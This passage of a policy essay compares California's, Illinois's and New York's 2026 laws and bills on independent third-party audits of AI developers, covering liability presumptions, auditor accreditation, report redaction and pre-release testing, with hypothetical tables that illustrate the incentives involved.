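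Governor Newsom signed a slimmer act on 9 September 2026, without the commission or the two tiers. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. A company may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

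The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, so no company has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that somebody performed an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This clause is weaker than it looks. It depends on the standard the auditor followed and does not mention whether the auditor was an IVO, so designation by itself seems to bring no advantage in court. It is also unclear which standards count. Earlier versions would have had a commission write them, but the final act only requires the agency to identify existing standards while it develops its criteria for IVOs. American courts could already consider whether a company had followed good practice in its industry. The clause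 mainly stops either side from arguing that an audit is irrelevant or that it settles the matter.

### Should a certificate create a presumption?

The main argument for a presumption is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A careful maker already spends money on safety, and a careless one can undercut it on price. Protection in court would reward the careful maker and give the careless one a reason to improve. It would also make the law more predictable. Without it, a jury would have to decide years later, after hearing rival experts, what reasonable care for a triage tool had required.

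Defenders can add that the presumption disadvantages patients less than it appears to. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the maker was careless. How much harder the presumption would make this depends on how much evidence the court requires to overturn it. The presumption might not affect a claim that the product was defective, because such claims often don't depend on the maker's care.

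However, a patient would have to show that a certified tool was carelessly built, when the maker holds most of the evidence, including the test logs and staff emails, and the assessor holds its own working papers. The early version of SB 813 also based its test on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury, even though the assessor might never have tested the latest update.

A presumption could make a certified tool less safe. Suppose ten patients a year are injured and sue the triage tool's maker, each claim is worth $2 million, and each patient has a 40% chance of winning. An extra test would cost the maker $1 million a year and prevent two of the ten injuries. The chances of winning in the table are invented, but any presumption that makes it harder for patients to win reduces what the maker saves by preventing injuries.

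| | Patient's chance of winning | Maker's expected payments per year | Value of the audit or certificate to the maker | Saving from the extra test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 40% | $8 million | None | $1.6 million |
| Audit counts as evidence | 35% | $7 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Legal presumption | 20% | $4 million | $4 million | $0.8 million |

Without a certificate, the maker pays for the test because it saves more than it costs. Under a presumption, the maker pays for it only if the certifier requires it. The certificate is also worth four times as much under a presumption as under the evidence rule, so the maker has four times as much to gain from a certifier who doesn't require the test. A presumption therefore makes patients more dependent on the assessor while giving the maker a stronger reason to find a lenient one.

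A complete shield would be riskier still. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, and could not then be sued for ordinary carelessness. The bill's synopsis lists no requirement for an outside assessor.

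California's clause seems the better choice for now. It lets a court give a thorough audit a lot of weight and a superficial one almost none, which matters because nobody yet knows how often a careless company would pass. But the clause gives companies little reason to hire an IVO, so few may do so.

### Illinois requires the audit

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires large frontier developers to undergo audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The thresholds, 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, match those in the June draft of the federal bill. Only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by the summer, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts expect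 about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed*, the bill's text as the Senate passed it, requires each of these companies to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency, describe material failures, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit method. It must also list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

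The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, but the text does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework is strict enough. The federal bill would require licensed verifiers to make that judgment. A developer could accept a high risk of catastrophe, describe its approach accurately, follow it and get a clean report.

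Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The bill gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy, as DLA Piper also found, although some law firms write that the state gets the full report. The company decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, so officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing.

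Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. A company that skips the audit, or breaks its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues expected an audit with moderate access to cost, and 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. An unfavourable audit brings no penalty in itself and doesn't stop a release, though Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that the findings could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives companies reason to fix faults before the auditor arrives, but also to choose an auditor who writes cautiously.

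### Who approves the auditors?

The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it names no body that examines auditors beforehand or keeps a list of them. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that an early draft would have let a next-door neighbour do the audit. Later amendments probably prevent that, but the company still makes the first judgement about an auditor's competence, and the state would have to challenge it afterwards.

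Industry groups objected mainly to this gap. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, Bos (2026) wrote for the trade association NetChoice that the act demands audits under "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not exist for frontier safety, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) similarly says the law describes a profession that does not exist. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, objected to the cost.

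The complaint about startups is weak as long as the threshold is $500 million in revenue. The complaint about standards is stronger, since even competent auditors have no agreed method for judging a frontier developer. But Bos overstates it, because accountants have a general assurance standard that they can apply to AI, and this audit mostly compares a company's conduct with its own documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. It suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the work by 2028.

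NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the industry's argument weak and points first to the act's start date. A deadline gives firms a reason to train auditors, which a voluntary scheme might never do. But the EU's deadline for high-risk systems did not produce the standards in time. Illinois runs a smaller risk than the EU did, because a developer that can't find an auditor faces a fine but can keep selling its models.

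OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will be audited, supported the bill despite the industry's objection, and Anthropic suggested some of the amendments. They may value a common national approach, or expect to pass easily. Either way, their support makes it harder to argue that companies cannot meet the duty.

### New York's bill would combine the two

New York legislators once included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, but it was dropped during negotiations that, according to NYU Stern's centre, industry heavily influenced. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would restore the requirement and create a state office to accredit the verifiers. This would be accreditation in the strict sense, since the office would judge verifiers' expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest.

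Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier that had no financial tie to them. From 1 January 2029, only accredited verifiers could do the work. The office would have to adopt its rules by 1 July 2028, leaving six months to accredit enough verifiers, which seems short. The office could also ban a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for a period after they leave, a stronger rule than the one California finally adopted for its registry of AI auditors under AB 1405.

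The bill also fixes some weaknesses in the Illinois act. The verifier would check whether the company's redactions were justified and report where the company's framework was too vague to assess. It would also report whether the company's public statements conflicted with the verifier's findings. The office and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report. The verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary.

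| | California's SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 | New York's A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies hire an assessor? | No | Yes, the largest developers, every year from 2028 | Yes, the largest developers, every year |
| Does the state approve assessors? | Yes, by designating IVOs | No | Yes, by accreditation, compulsory from 2029 |
| What the assessor examines | Risks of an AI system or model | Compliance with the act, including the company's own framework | Compliance with the company's own framework |
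| Can the state see the full report? | Not addressed | No explicit right | Yes, on request |
| Effect in lawsuits over harm | Relevant, not conclusive | Not specified | Not specified |
| Status | Signed 9 September 2026 | Signed July 2026 | In committee when introduced, 29 July 2026 |

A11636 went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology on the day it was introduced. If the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year, when the current term ends, a member will have to reintroduce it.

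California chose to approve assessors before requiring assessments partly because earlier attempts to require audits had failed. In July, the Assembly committee reported that several earlier bills had included audit duties, among them a version of the state's frontier AI law, but none had become law with the duty intact. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standard. If that is right, SB 813 could make a later audit duty easier to pass.

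The two states' laws might also work together by accident, since a developer could hire a California IVO to do its Illinois audit. But the criteria for IVOs aren't due until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so the first IVOs may not be available in time for the first audits.

### When an assessor can stop a sale

An assessment carries the most legal weight when a company can't sell its system without passing. The EU will require this for some biometric systems. Vietnam's AI law goes further, according to Cooley, and requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

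Anthropic now wants something similar for the most advanced models. In 2024 it thought the right standards would take years to work out. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with aircraft and called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The company also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from pooled funds. Anthropic can afford tests that smaller rivals can't, but the proposal would also let a regulator stop the release of Anthropic's own models.

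A company that can't sell until it passes has a strong reason to fix faults, but also to dispute the findings. The assessor could keep a useful product from patients by wrongly failing the triage tool, or share the blame for deaths by wrongly passing it. It would be safer for the assessor to report the evidence and a public authority to decide, as in FedRAMP's process for cloud services.

The case for this power depends on the kind of harm. If the triage tool misses heart attacks, hospitals can notice, courts can award damages and the maker can fix the tool. These remedies help little after an engineered epidemic, when the developer might be unable to pay for even a small part of the damage. So a required audit, or a check before release, makes more sense for catastrophic risks than for the risks of most ordinary products, even though assessors are worst at measuring catastrophic risks.

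### What would settle it

*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter from the technology trade association CCIA, asks Illinois to study four questions before requiring audits: whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to ensure consistency and accountability, and whether the state needs to license them. A study can list firms and standards, but only audits can show whether two firms reach the same conclusion. The reports Illinois developers must publish will at least show who did each audit and by what method.

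The most useful figure for judging a legal presumption that certified companies were careful would be the share of careless companies that pass. Suppose 80 of 100 companies are careful and 20 are careless, and 95% of the careful ones get a certificate.

| Share of careless makers that pass | Certified makers | Careless makers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88 | 12 (about 14%) |
| 10% | 78 | 2 (under 3%) |

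In the upper row, a certificate reduces the chance that a maker is careless only from 20% to 14%, so a court should give it little weight. In the lower row, a certificate is strong evidence of care, and a presumption based on it would seldom protect a careless maker.

California could check IVOs' verdicts by sending a second team to reassess a random sample of the systems they have passed. The act doesn't provide for such checks. IVOs have to report their methods and any changes in their funding, but not how many clients they passed or failed, so the legislature would need to require those results too. The second team would need the same access as the first and no prospect of being hired by the makers.

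Illinois will have too few developers for such a count. The state could still assign a second auditor to one or two of them each year, if the legislature gave officials the right to read both unredacted reports. If the second auditors kept finding serious failures that the first had missed, the state would have good grounds to approve or choose auditors itself.
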